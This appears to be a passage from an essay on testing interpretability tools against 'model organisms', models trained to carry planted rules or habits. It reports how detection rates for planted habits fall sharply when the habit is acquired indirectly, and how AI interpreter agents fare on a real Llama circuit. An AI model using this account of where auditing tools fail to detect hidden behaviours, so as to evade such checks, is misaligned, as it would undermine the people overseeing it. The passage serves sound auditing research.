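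Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that Pando's models had lost some of their general abilities. (A *model organism* is a model trained to show a particular behaviour so that researchers can study it.) In a sample of 80 that had learned only to decide, chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original Gemma's, and a measure of how natural their reasoning looked had fallen to 47%. One of them produced no output when asked to explain a decision.

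Wang and colleagues retrained these 80 models on the same rules by preference optimisation, which restored much of what the models had lost. The logit lens improved most at recovering rules in the models whose general knowledge and chat quality improved most. This is only a correlation, and in Wang and colleagues' own models with planted medical biases, a similar relationship ran in opposite directions for different biases. Still, the result leaves open whether the logit lens failed on Pando because of its own limits or because fine-tuning had damaged the models.

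Success on a planted system is also weak evidence, because some ways of planting a behaviour make it unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the models showed a given habit about equally often. They then trained further "student" models on answers written by models that already had the habit.

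An investigator using an activation oracle identified the habit 41% of the time in the directly trained models but 16% in the students. The rate was 11% for models that had picked up the habit during an otherwise normal stage of training, which is closer to how an unplanned habit might arise. A developer who tested the oracle only on the easiest models would therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

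Szablewski and colleagues took two precautions that any such test could use. First, they gave an investigator only the models' ordinary answers, and excluded a group of models whose habit the investigator could often guess from those answers. Second, for three of their four main tools, they applied the scoring for one habit to models with a different habit. This shows how often the scoring would detect a habit, such as mentioning submarines, in a model that nobody had trained to have it.

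Even the ranking of interpreters on synthetic networks may not carry over to ordinary language models. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on a circuit that one such model, Llama-3-8B, uses to add three numbers. Gemini had identified the most tasks on the synthetic networks, but it described only one of this circuit's ten components correctly, while Claude described eight and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini often mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it.

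The agent had little chance to make this mistake on the synthetic networks, because every component it had to explain there had a function. The Llama circuit includes some components that look important but make little difference when altered. Always assigning a function to a component therefore doesn't lower an agent's score on the synthetic networks, but lowers it a lot on the Llama circuit. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because it relies on a single natural circuit whose reference answers the researchers had to work out by experiment.

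With a planted rule, researchers can determine whether an interpretation is right, but somebody still chose the rule, as one would expect from the regress objection. Pando's rules consist of named fields, and the gradient-based methods score each field, so the test suits them well. If the decision had depended on how pushy the advert sounded, they would have had no field to score. The researchers drew the trees at random, so they could not favour a particular one, but they had already decided that every rule would be a tree. A test would depend less on any one person's idea of a typical rule if several people wrote the rules and the models were trained using several methods.

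Unlike someone who studies neural networks, the builder at the lake needn't worry that her planted rules are stored differently from her ordinary ones, because both are lines of code and produce the same kind of log. But her test covers only the kinds of rules she thought to plant. If every planted rule is triggered by a single agent, a perfect score won't show whether her interpreter would notice three agents acting together. She could ask colleagues to write some of the rules and keep them from her until she has finished revising her prompt.
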